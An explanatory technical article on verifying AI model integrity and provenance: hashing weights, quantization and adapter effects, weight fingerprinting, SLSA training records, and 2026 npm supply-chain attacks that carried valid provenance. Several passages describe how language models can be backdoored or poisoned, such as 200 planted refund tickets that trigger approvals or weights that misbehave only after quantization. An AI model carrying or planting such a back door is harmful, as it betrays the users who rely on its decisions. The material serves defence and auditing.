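where the addition discards any overflow. The order of addition doesn't matter, which suits training data that a program shuffles. A dataset's owner can remove one photograph by subtracting its digest, without hashing the rest again. The order of a model's weights does matter, so for models Sentry includes each block's position in its hash.

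Gan and Ghodsi first copied a model's scattered layers into one continuous area of GPU memory before hashing them. This doubled the memory needed, and GPUs usually have little to spare. Hashing the layers in place was usually faster and took only 54 extra megabytes for the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL. A third version, usually the slowest, produces a digest for each layer, so an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning did not change certain layers.

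Lattice hashing ran up to 500 times as fast on the GPU as on a CPU. With a Merkle tree, the largest speedup was 269-fold, using the hash function SHA-3. For SHA-256, the OMS default, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30-fold, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. It reached 52-fold on a data-centre GPU. Signing a single digest added about 9 milliseconds. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. GPT2-XL has only 1.6 billion parameters, so Sentry's speed on much larger models split across several GPUs is unknown.

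Sentry's tree digest won't match the ordinary file digest in an OMS manifest. Sentry also computes it from the weights in memory, so two files in different formats could give the same digest if they load as the same numbers in the same order, even though the files' bytes differ.

### Three senses of "the same model"

People may mean any of the following:

- **Identical bytes:** every file has the same digest.
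- **Recorded derivation:** someone produced one set of weights from the other by a step whose inputs and settings are on record. Ideally another person can repeat the step and get the same result.
- **Indistinguishable behaviour:** nobody can tell the two models apart by their outputs, for a stated set of inputs and within a stated tolerance.

Common changes to a model affect these differently:

| Case | Identical bytes | Recorded derivation | Indistinguishable behaviour |
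|---|---|---|---|
| New file format | No | Yes, with the converter and its version | Normally |
| Quantization | No | Only with detailed settings | Often close, but not guaranteed |
| Merged adapter | No | Yes, with the base model, adapter and scaling | No, by design |
| New tokenizer or chat template | Weights only | Yes, if someone recorded the edit | Often not |
| Hosted model | Customer can't check | Customer relies on the provider | Customer can test only the replies |

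Moving weights out of a file format that can contain code is good security practice, but it invalidates the old signature. Liu and Tsai converted a developer's published weights for a small Qwen model to GGUF and got a file identical to the full-precision one that a third party had released. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights with different metadata, which would change the file's digest.

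A quantizer stores each weight as a small whole number and gives each block of weights a shared scale. With a scale of 0.1, it would store 0.234 as 2, which the program would read back as 0.2. The quantizer searches for the scale with the smallest error, and a tiny rounding difference can lead to a different scale.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same file on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with an x86 processor. With default builds of the software, three of the four formats produced different bytes on the two machines. The Apple build combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Turning this off made all four formats match. In the one format they measured, the change raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same model and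 get different files that perform almost equally well.

This compiler setting was one of two missing details that Liu and Tsai had to supply in their rebuilds. The other was the precision of each part of the model, because a label such as "Q4_K_M" did not show which parts the publisher had stored more precisely. Many quantizers also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text, the values differed slightly, and using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). A useful record must therefore include the digest of the original calibration file, and the publisher must supply the file.

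Even a perfect rebuild doesn't guarantee that a quantized model behaves like the original. In one known attack, someone prepares full-precision weights that behave well until they are quantized. The rebuild would match exactly, because the quantizer worked correctly.

**Merged adapter.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a task. In the common method called LoRA, the adjusted matrix is

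W′ = W + sBA

where W is the original matrix, A and B are much smaller matrices, and s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers while A and B together contain 131,072. Merging replaces W with W′, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Anyone with the original model, the adapter and s can repeat the merge, provided they also use the same rounding.

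An operator can instead leave the adapter separate and apply it while the model runs. The original files still pass verification, although the model now behaves differently. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some deployments combine models, adapters and prompt templates in real time. In that case no single file represents the finished model, and the operator has to verify each part and record how the parts fit together.

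Changing a model's tokenizer or chat template can alter its behavior even if the weights stay the same. For example, if a new tokenizer gives the word "deny" the number that used to mean "approve", the model will process "deny" as "approve". An edited chat template can add an instruction to every conversation. OMS detects either change if the signer included the file. GGUF stores the tokenizer and template in the same file as the weights, so editing the template changes the file's digest, but the digest alone doesn't reveal which part changed.

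A customer who uses a hosted model over a network has no file to hash. The provider could publish a signed manifest for the model it intends to run, but this would not show that the model produced the replies. Sharif, in a draft standard for signing each stage of a model's life, points out that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version. Customers can test the model's behaviour by comparing its replies with those of a known copy.

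The refund company cares mainly about behaviour, because that is what the evaluators measured. It can rely on the evaluation if the model's bytes are identical and the prompts, tools and other software are also the same. A record of how the model was derived shows what has changed since the evaluation, which helps the company decide which tests to repeat.

### Fingerprints of the weights

Signatures don't help when nobody kept records or when someone hides them. An OMS signature is a separate file, so a dishonest company can delete it, rename the model and sign the weights as its own work with a new, valid signature.

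A weight fingerprint can expose this kind of copying, even if the original developer never signed anything. It is a set of measurements of a model's weights that tends to survive fine-tuning, so similar fingerprints suggest that two models share an ancestor. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool for comparing fingerprints. Cisco cited the coding model Composer 2, which Cursor built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, as an example of why customers need to know a model's ancestry.

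The kit starts by comparing the models' configuration files, and can classify two models as related if their architectures are identical. A match at this stage is weak evidence, since anyone can train a new model with a published configuration. When the result is ambiguous, the kit examines the weights for five signals:

- the geometric relationships between the vectors that represent different tokens (words or parts of words)
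- the lengths of those vectors, which reflect how often tokens appeared in training
- the values in the normalization layers, small layers that fine-tuning changes very little
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the direct correlation between weights in corresponding layers, which is close to zero for models trained independently

The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a relationship. It also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models often share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer but have no weights in common.

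Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which works out to three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as training a four-layer model to imitate a twelve-layer one. The kit recognized every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy in the test.

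One false match among 56 unrelated pairs is a good result for single comparisons, but the kit can also search a database of about 150 base models. At that error rate, a model unrelated to any of them would falsely match two or three. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs.

Even a correct match doesn't prove where a model came from. A high score doesn't show which of two models came first, whether both came from a third, who made the copy, or whether they had permission. Most importantly for security, a copy with a back door can be almost identical to the original. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit to a model's token vectors escaped their statistical tests for tampering. A fingerprint is useful for challenging a company's account of where its model came from, but the refund company shouldn't use one to approve a download.

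### What a valid signature leaves open

A model can be harmful even if its signature is genuine and its files are unaltered. An attacker might train a model that reviews refund requests to approve any request containing a particular order number. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, and Google warned in 2023 that inspecting the model can't rule it out.

A signer may not know that a model has a problem. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Gan and Ghodsi describe how an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and change what it serves. A lab that trained on the altered data would sign the resulting model in good faith.

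A dishonest signer is harder to guard against. CoSAI leaves users to decide whom to trust, and to trust a signer less after discovering a false claim. The risk of losing trust may deter companies that have a reputation to protect, but it doesn't help the first victims. CoSAI goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, because if the refund model contains a back door, the lab's signature is evidence that the lab released it.

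## What a record of training or building can establish

A signature on the refund model shows who released it. The refund company may also want to know which base model, data and code the lab used to make it. A provenance record lists these, and the main format for such records comes from SLSA.

### What the record contains

SLSA provenance is an in-toto Statement whose `subject` gives the digests of the files that came out of a build. SLSA divides the predicate into a build definition, which describes what somebody asked the platform to do, and run details, which describe one particular run. The main fields are:

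- `buildType`: the kind of build, which tells a reader how to interpret the other fields
- `externalParameters`: values that the platform's user chose, such as a repository and a branch
- `internalParameters`: values that the platform set itself
- `resolvedDependencies`: what the build fetched, such as the exact commit that the branch pointed to that day
- `builder.id`: the build platform, including the people and hardware behind it
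- `metadata` and `byproducts`: start and finish times, logs and the like

Suppose an attacker copies the agent program's repository, adds a back door and builds the copy on the same hosted service as the real project. The service signs a truthful record, and the only sign of the attack is the repository's address in `externalParameters`. Verifiers must therefore check those parameters, and SLSA advises them to reject any they don't recognise. They don't need to check the internal parameters, because they already rely on the platform. They must also accept only particular pairs of signer and platform. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub's build service but not for Google's.

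The list of dependencies is complete only on a "best effort" basis, even at SLSA's highest level, so the build may have used files that aren't on it.

### The three Build Levels

How far to believe a record depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's *Build* overview defines three levels:

| Level | What the platform does | What forging a record takes |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Generates provenance automatically, perhaps unsigned | Editing a text file |
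| Build Level 2 | Runs the build on a hosted service, which generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build Level 3 | Also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

An employee who wants to ship an altered agent program under a clean record can change the commit in the record at Level 1. At Level 2 she has to get past the hosted service, but her own build script runs there and might be able to reach the signing key. Level 3 puts the key out of the script's reach. It also gives every build a fresh environment, so she can't leave something behind to alter a colleague's build.

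The record alone doesn't show which level applies, so someone has to assess the platform and then decide how far to trust records that carry its `builder.id`.

SLSA Level 3 has limits that matter for training. It allows the user's own build steps to report the digests of the output. This adds little risk for ordinary software, because a build could always download a finished file and return it as its own work. Level 3 also guarantees only that a "well-intentioned build" runs securely. It doesn't stop a producer from doing something risky, such as sending part of the work to a machine outside the platform. Attackers have since obtained valid provenance for malicious releases, as a later section describes.

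SLSA (2025) released the current version of the specification, 1.2, in November 2025. It keeps these levels and adds a track for how changes get into source code. Two more tracks are still drafts. According to SLSA's *current activities*, one would have hardware check the state of the build machine before work starts, and the other would record how each dependency entered the build.

### A record for a fine-tuning run

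If training is a kind of build, SLSA provenance can describe it too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the details worth recording: the data, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the computing hardware, and the run's times, logs and outputs. All of these fit into SLSA's fields.

Suppose the lab fine-tunes an open model on old refund tickets. It rents a service, train.example, that fetches the inputs and runs the lab's script in a container. The subject is the pair of weights files from the manifest in the previous section, and all values are invented:

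```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "weights-1.safetensors", "digest": { "sha256": "07d5c9..." } },
    { "name": "weights-2.safetensors", "digest": { "sha256": "b46e30..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "https://train.example/fine-tune/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
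        "repository": "https://code.example/lab/refund-train",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "baseModel": "https://hub.example/base-7b",
        "dataset": "https://data.example/refund-tickets-v3",
        "image": "https://images.example/trainer",
        "learningRate": "0.00002",
        "epochs": "3",
        "seed": "17"
      },
      "internalParameters": { "gpus": "8", "driver": "590.1" },
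      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "7c1e04..." } },
        { "name": "baseModel", "digest": { "sha256": "e09a5b..." } },
        { "name": "dataset", "digest": { "sha256": "3d77f2..." } },
        { "name": "image", "digest": { "sha256": "c5128e..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "https://train.example/managed/v2" },
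      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-0412",
        "startedOn": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-02T20:40:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "training.log", "digest": { "sha256": "91bb6d..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The service signs the whole record, but it didn't see everything in it equally well:

| Item | Who observed it | What stays open |
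|---|---|---|
| Code commit | The service, when it fetched the repository | Whether anyone reviewed the code |
| Base model | The service, which hashed the download | How somebody else trained it |
| Dataset | The service, which hashed the files | Where the tickets came from, and whether the script read them all |
| Container image | The service, which started it | Whether the libraries inside have flaws |
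| Learning rate, epochs, seed | The lab chose them and the service noted the request | Whether the script obeyed |
| GPUs and driver | The service, from its own inventory | Whether the inventory is right |
| Times | The service's clock | What happened in between |
| Training log | The lab's script wrote it and the service hashed it | Whether the entries are true |
| Weights | Perhaps only the lab's script, which reported the digests | Whether this training produced them |

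This assumes that the build service fetches and hashes the inputs itself. At Level 2, SLSA lets the user's own build fill in `resolvedDependencies`, in which case the lab is vouching for its own data. A careful verifier checks the platform's documentation to see who fills in the field.

The last row is the most troublesome. A dishonest lab could write a script that trains for eleven hours, discards the result and outputs weights prepared elsewhere and hidden in the container. Every entry in the record would be true, but the record would also identify the script and the container, so anyone with access to them could look for the substitution.

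A training record can cover hyperparameters without listing each one. SLSA recommends moving settings into a file beside the code, so that checking the commit also checks the settings. Tan and colleagues suggest recording some values only as hashes. Hashing does little to hide a single short number, such as a learning rate, because anyone can hash the likely values and compare.

### Where training differs from compiling

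**Reproducibility.** Anyone with a program's source code and build tools can sometimes rebuild it and compare digests. If the digests match, they no longer have to trust the original build platform. Training can seldom be repeated this exactly, partly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and each training step carries the resulting differences into the next.

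Engineers can fix the order of calculations, but this can slow the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites one approach, designed for running models, that reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. For training, Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, describes earlier work that exactly reproduced seven models by recording the random choices and patching the remaining sources of variation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a frontier model, describes deterministic calculation throughout training, with "minimal performance overhead". Large models can therefore now be reproduced bit for bit, at least by a developer working on its own machines.

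To repeat the training, an outsider would need the data, the same hardware and software versions, and the money for another run. Hatta points out that even the most complete class of release under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, with all 17 components disclosed, doesn't guarantee that a user can rebuild identical weights. So in practice the refund company has to take the platform's record on trust. Deterministic training would help an auditor given access by the lab, who could rerun the training between two saved checkpoints and compare digests without paying for the whole run.

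SLSA's model of a build is one isolated process that starts clean and finishes. A large training run lasts for weeks, and when machines fail, it restarts from its last checkpoint, perhaps on different hardware. An attacker who can alter a stored checkpoint can thus alter the model without touching the code or the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint when long jobs run in a shared environment, although their signing library leaves this off by default because checkpoints are so large. The claim about the finished model then depends on a record of every segment of the run, each of which starts from the checkpoint that the previous one produced.

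A digest suits a frozen dataset, but many datasets keep changing as people clean and extend them, often without a new version number, and some are logs that keep growing. A record that gives only a dataset's address shows where the data came from but not what the dataset contained when the lab retrieved it. A lab can instead hash every example separately, which would let it show later whether a particular document was in the training set. This makes the record much larger, and Chaudhuri and colleagues left open how detailed the record should be.

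A lab that wants to keep a dataset secret can publish only its digest. The digest commits the lab to one exact set of bytes, so the lab can't later show a regulator a cleaner dataset and claim it is the original. The refund company can't see the data, so it learns only that some dataset existed.

Training can be manipulated even when the dataset is complete and public, because the order in which a model sees its examples can affect what it learns. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) treats provenance as evidence of which datasets were eligible for a run. It adds zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about data without revealing the data, to show which batches the training actually used.

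Engineers routinely change training runs by hand while they are in progress. If the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, suddenly jumps, an engineer might lower the learning rate, skip some data and resume from the previous day's saved state. The original build definition is then wrong. At SLSA Level 3, a platform that lets people influence a running build from outside must capture every such interaction as an external parameter. Most labs would find this inconvenient, but without it they can claim only that the run started with the recorded settings, not that those settings produced the model.

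### Systems that record training

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, guard against a dishonest script by not letting developers supply scripts. Their platform is an independent observer between the developer and the public, and they suggest that a consumer protection agency could back it. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform then trains the model in a fixed workflow, hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record and produces a signed inventory of the model's components.

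The record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds to produce regardless of training time, which is about 3% of the shortest run (13 seconds) and under 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds). These were small jobs on one consumer graphics card. Hashing alone takes much longer for a large model, as Kliukovkin's test with 140 gigabytes showed.

The main drawback is limited flexibility. The prototype handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, and developers can't run their own code. That ban has a gap, because some TensorFlow model files can contain code. The platform loads them in a safe mode inside a container, but if that protection fails, an uploaded model could tamper with the process that observes it.

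*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) lets developers keep their own pipelines and runs the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the computer that the operator isn't meant to read or alter. A small program beside each stage hashes that stage's inputs and outputs, then signs a record with a key from the TEE. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the original data. The prototype stores the records in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

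In preliminary tests on fine-tuning two kinds of language model, *Atlas* slowed training by less than 8%. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half compared with an unoptimized version of the system. The prototype used a TEE on Intel processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues describe support for GPUs as an open problem. This is a serious gap, because most of the computation in training a large model runs on GPUs. The paper also leaves physical attacks on the hardware out of scope.

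Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, presented a pipeline at OpenSSF Community Day Europe in October 2026 that combines existing tools. Marquez tracks which data each job used, remote attestation covers the state of the training machines, and SLSA provenance signed through Sigstore covers the resulting files. Adapters turn the ordinary event messages of machine-learning tools into signed tokens. The pipeline promotes a model to the next stage only if the required evidence is present, and in their tests it detected stages that were unverified or out of order. Their abstract gives no costs. Of the three designs, this one is the easiest to adopt for a company that already has a training pipeline, though the company must also trust every adapter.

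### Ingredients and process

*AIBoMGen* takes its name from the AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, a structured list of a model's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX's ML-BOM and the AI profile of SPDX 3.0, extend existing formats for listing software components. For the refund model, an AIBOM would list the base model, the ticket dataset, the software libraries and their licences.

SLSA compares a software bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene and sealing standards that make the label credible. Such a label can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe ALOHA, a tool that compiles AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for models on Hugging Face from their published metadata. ALOHA doesn't monitor training, so it can't detect a dataset that the uploader forgot to mention, and signing the AIBOM would preserve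 the omission.

A list is better when it shows how its author knows each item. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a generator that marks attributes as declared, inferred or unresolved. However, a lack of suitable tools is still an obstacle. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) built a generator for the SPDX profile because they found few generators that follow the standard.

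C2PA, a standard that began with signed records for photographs and video, comes closer to describing a process. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients of a fine-tuned model. Each ingredient has its own digest and may have its own signed record. A checkpoint's ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data, so the records link the checkpoints of a long run into a chain. A LoRA adapter is recorded in the same way, but C2PA offers two ways to describe the adapter in use, either as a fine-tuned model or as one of two models working together. A program that reads the first form must account for the fact that the adapter is useless without its base model. The document leaves hyperparameters and the security of the training environment to future guidance, so a C2PA record can show what a model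 was derived from but little about how the training went.

A separate bill of materials for AI is useful even if SLSA provenance and a model card (a short public description of a model) together hold the same information. Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted the need for one in 2024 because of that overlap. But when a dataset turns out to contain stolen records, a company with 300 models wants to search one inventory for the dataset's name, and only then examine the provenance of the models it finds.

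### From a valid record to a true description

Suppose the record for run-0412 passes every check. To conclude that the lab trained this model as described, the refund company needs six premises:

1. **The expected platform signed the record.** The company can check this itself, as long as it knows which signer to expect for train.example.
2. **The record is about these files.** The company hashes its own copy. If it runs a compressed version, the premise fails at once, and it needs a second record for the compression.
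3. **Nobody forged the contents.** This depends on the platform's level, which the company takes from an assessor or from the platform's own statements.
4. **The platform saw what it recorded.** This holds for the commit. It may not hold for the learning rate the script used, or for the link between the training and the weights.
5. **Nothing important is missing.** No signature can show this. It takes a platform that closes off other inputs, as *AIBoMGen* tries to do, or one that logs them all.
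6. **The names mean what the company thinks.** "refund-tickets-v3" is a label. Unless somebody has looked at the data behind the digest, the company knows only that the lab used a particular file.

Suppose all six are true, but an insider added 200 invented tickets to the dataset a week before the run. In each ticket, the customer quotes the same order number and the clerk approves the refund. The service fetches the dataset, hashes it correctly, trains the model and signs an accurate record. The model has a back door even though the lab trained it exactly as described.

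*AIBoMGen* would accept a dataset designed to plant a back door, as Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge, because the platform checks the dataset's structure and not the intent behind it. Reproducible training wouldn't help either, because a perfect rebuild would reproduce the back door.

If the insider had swapped the dataset after the lab approved it, the digest in the record would differ from the approved one, and a verifier who compared them would catch the change. Provenance can extend this protection to earlier steps if the lab also treats each cleaning and labelling step as a build with its own record. The 200 tickets would then appear as an addition at a particular step, under somebody's account. But the earliest record would still depend on raw data that a person or a program accepted without a record of its own.

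After the discovery, the lab can also search the record for the digest 3d77f2... and find every model it trained on the poisoned tickets, including those other teams built on top of run-0412. Without the record, the lab would have to rely on what its engineers remember.

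## Malicious releases that carried valid provenance

The insider with the 200 tickets is a made-up example, but in 2026 real attackers repeatedly published malicious software with genuine, correctly signed provenance. They used ordinary code packages, mostly on npm, the main JavaScript registry, rather than model weights. But some of the packages came from AI companies or served AI agents, and model training has weaknesses that closely resemble the ones these attackers exploited.

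Most of the attacks exploited trusted publishing, in which a maintainer tells a registry which repository and workflow may release a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token that the registry accepts, so the maintainer doesn't need to store a long-lived key that someone could steal. The workflow can also use its identity to get a signing certificate from Fulcio, so npm attaches provenance automatically. But any code that runs inside the approved workflow can obtain a token and publish, as TanStack's *Postmortem* points out.

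### The TanStack attack

TanStack maintains popular JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two for each package.

The attacker had submitted a code change that morning from an outside account. One of TanStack's workflows built the submitted code to measure its size, which ran the attacker's program. The workflow's author had tried to limit what such code could do, but the limits didn't cover a cache of downloaded libraries that the project's workflows shared. The program left altered files in the cache, and the attacker withdrew the submission. About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. That workflow loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code, which obtained an identity token and published the malicious releases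 directly to npm.

The attacker didn't steal an npm key, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the release workflow was unmodified. All 84 releases had attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. The malicious files came from the cache, so a user who followed the attestations back to the main branch would have found only TanStack's own code.

The malware searched each machine that installed an infected package for passwords and keys, then used them to infect other packages that the victim maintained. According to the SLSA project, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* also lists malicious versions of two Python packages for AI developers, mistralai and guardrails-ai. Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack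 npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the releases. TanStack had no internal alert and considers itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests. Malware that didn't break them might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

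### Did Level 3 fail?

Several reports said the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, which would mean that the attack had defeated SLSA's highest build level. The security firm StepSecurity took this view and wrote that "a compromised build step can produce a validly-attested but malicious package."

The SLSA project agreed that the attestations were genuine but replied that npm's provenance meets only Level 2. TanStack's builds could reach the signing identity and influence each other, which Level 3 forbids. Level 3 specifically bans one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses.

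This reading is the better one, although SLSA has an obvious interest in it. SLSA's rules are explicit, and TanStack's own account shows how the attack broke them. StepSecurity also could not have inferred Level 3 from a valid signature alone.

A Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack at the cache. It would not have fixed TanStack's original mistake of running a stranger's code with access to shared resources, which SLSA treats as outside its scope. It also would not stop malicious code in a library that the release build declared as a dependency. The platform would run the library in isolation and then sign accurate provenance for the infected result. StepSecurity's general warning therefore applies to Level 3 too, although this attack didn't test Level 3.

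To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared release workflow instead of writing their own, so they must trust whoever controls that workflow.

GitHub has since closed the route that the TanStack attacker used. In June, it announced that workflows an outsider can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Workflows that run when a developer pushes code can still write to that cache, so one build can still affect another. This change alone therefore doesn't bring GitHub Actions to Level 3.

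### Releases with no attestation

Seventeen months before the TanStack attack, attackers used GitHub's build cache to compromise Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, and published four malicious versions in two rounds. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how attestations helped investigators tell the rounds apart.

The first round of malicious releases had valid attestations from the project's usual workflow, so investigators knew that the malicious code had entered through either the source repository or the build. They later traced it to the cache. The second round had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. The attackers had published it with an old publishing key, which the project had apparently left active after adopting trusted publishing.

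A user's software could have rejected the second round if it had required an attestation for every Ultralytics release. This rule works only if a project attests consistently and the installer has that information. The first round would still have passed.

### Malicious code in the source

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript data-storage library with about 620 million downloads in the previous 30 days. The attacker added malware to the source repository and released version 6.0.0 through the project's normal workflow, which built and attested it. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) compared this version with the preceding release candidate and found that the only differences were two added malware files and an edited settings file that ran them on installation. The rest of the library still worked.

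Snyk, a security firm, found 11 malicious releases among the maintainer's packages. Eight were still the default download more than an hour and a half after the first appeared. The malware also spread to other people's packages, and Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* reports counts ranging from about 400 to more than 2,200 packages and artifacts. GitHub had marked one of the malicious changes "verified", which meant that GitHub had signed it, not that the maintainer had approved it.

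In a smaller attack on 9 September, someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes to alter dforge-mcp, an MCP server package. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker edited the release workflow to publish without human involvement, then released a version containing a loader called GHAPPIER. That version was the latest for about 36 minutes. The loader ran only when someone started the server, not when they installed the package. CloudSEK, which investigated the attack, found no evidence that the loader had compromised any organisation.

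The provenance was valid in both cases, and npm's signature check would have accepted the GHAPPIER release. A Level 3 platform would have made no difference, because it would still have built the malicious source. GHAPPIER's attestation was still useful because it identified the attacker's exact change to the code, whereas TanStack's attestations led back to clean source.

Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes an attack on Red Hat's packages on 1 June. An attacker with a maintainer's account created temporary branches, put a fake release workflow on them and published more than 30 packages. The protections on the main branch did not apply to the temporary branches. Users could still have rejected these releases by checking the branch in the provenance record and accepting only releases from main.

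### A repository name with a new owner

Checking the repository's name can also fail, because a name can pass to a new owner. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* describes a flaw that Bloom Security researchers reported to GitHub in June 2026 and that became public in October. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm checked only the name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository without updating npm, a stranger could often register the old name and publish the package from there.

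If the agent program's maintainers move their project from oldlab/agent to newlab/agent but leave the old name in npm's settings, an attacker who registers oldlab/agent can release a malicious version with valid provenance. Users who expect newlab/agent will notice the wrong name, but those who saved the old name before the move won't see anything wrong unless their software also compares the repository's permanent number.

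Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. GitHub now ties a publishing arrangement to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release, and unused arrangements expire after 48 hours. GitHub hasn't said whether the fix covers arrangements that had published before the change.

### What the remedies cover

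The remedies that SLSA discusses would have had different effects on these attacks:

| Remedy | TanStack | keyv and GHAPPIER | Reused repository name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated build platform | Blocks the cache route | No effect | No effect |
| Source-review attestation | No effect, because the source was clean | Helps if a second person must approve changes | May reveal a repository with no earlier history |
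| Independent rebuilding | Produces a clean copy | Reproduces the malware | Helps only if the rebuilder uses the right repository |
| Alert on failed runs | Catches both batches | Misses them if the runs succeed | Misses it if the run succeeds |

Attestations from SLSA's Source Track record who was involved in a change, whether the branch was protected and whether the change met the project's review rules. Users can require one of these in addition to build provenance. If keyv had required a second person's approval, the attacker would have needed another account or would have had to turn the rule off, which the source attestation should reveal. However, many packages have only one maintainer, so there may be nobody else to approve a change. A reviewer can also miss malicious code like GHAPPIER's loader, which was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file.

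An independent rebuilder compiles the published source on separate machines and distributes its own copy. Linux distributions have long worked this way. Nesbitt notes that Debian and Fedora build packages on their own systems from source that vetted packagers upload. A rebuilder working from TanStack's source would not have loaded the poisoned cache. If the build was reproducible, comparing the rebuilder's copy with TanStack's would also have exposed the attack. Rebuilding keyv, however, would have produced the same malware.

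**Alerts on failed runs.** Because the malware broke TanStack's tests, the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and both runs ended in failure. The malicious packages appeared on npm eight seconds before one run ended and six seconds before the other did. An alert for any release from a failed run could therefore have warned TanStack almost immediately after publication. An attacker can avoid this alert by keeping the tests working. An alert for releases that bypass the normal publishing step would be harder to evade, and TanStack has proposed checking for these.

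npm also lets maintainers hold a release for approval, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says they can approve it only after a malware scan is complete. If TanStack had held all its releases this way, a maintainer would have had a chance to notice 84 unexpected versions. This offers less protection when the attacker controls the account that gives the approval.

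According to InfoQ (2026), npm also makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This delay may slow down someone who hijacks an npm account, but it may not stop someone who publishes by pushing code to GitHub, as the keyv attacker did.

### Which remedies work for training

Isolation matters as much for training as for ordinary builds. Suppose train.example saves time by keeping a preprocessed copy of each dataset in a cache that all the lab's jobs can change. A contractor's experiment could replace the copy of refund-tickets-v3. The next release run would then train on the altered tickets, but its provenance would list the original dataset's digest. The platform can prevent this by keeping release runs separate from experiments and checking the digest of every cached dataset before using it. Saved checkpoints need the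 same protection.

Source review works well for training scripts and settings, but less well for data. A reviewer could read 200 new refund tickets, though not the billions of documents in a large training set. The lab can still record who added each batch of data, which automated checks it passed and which samples a person read. These records would help investigators after an attack, but a small amount of poisoned data could easily fall outside the samples.

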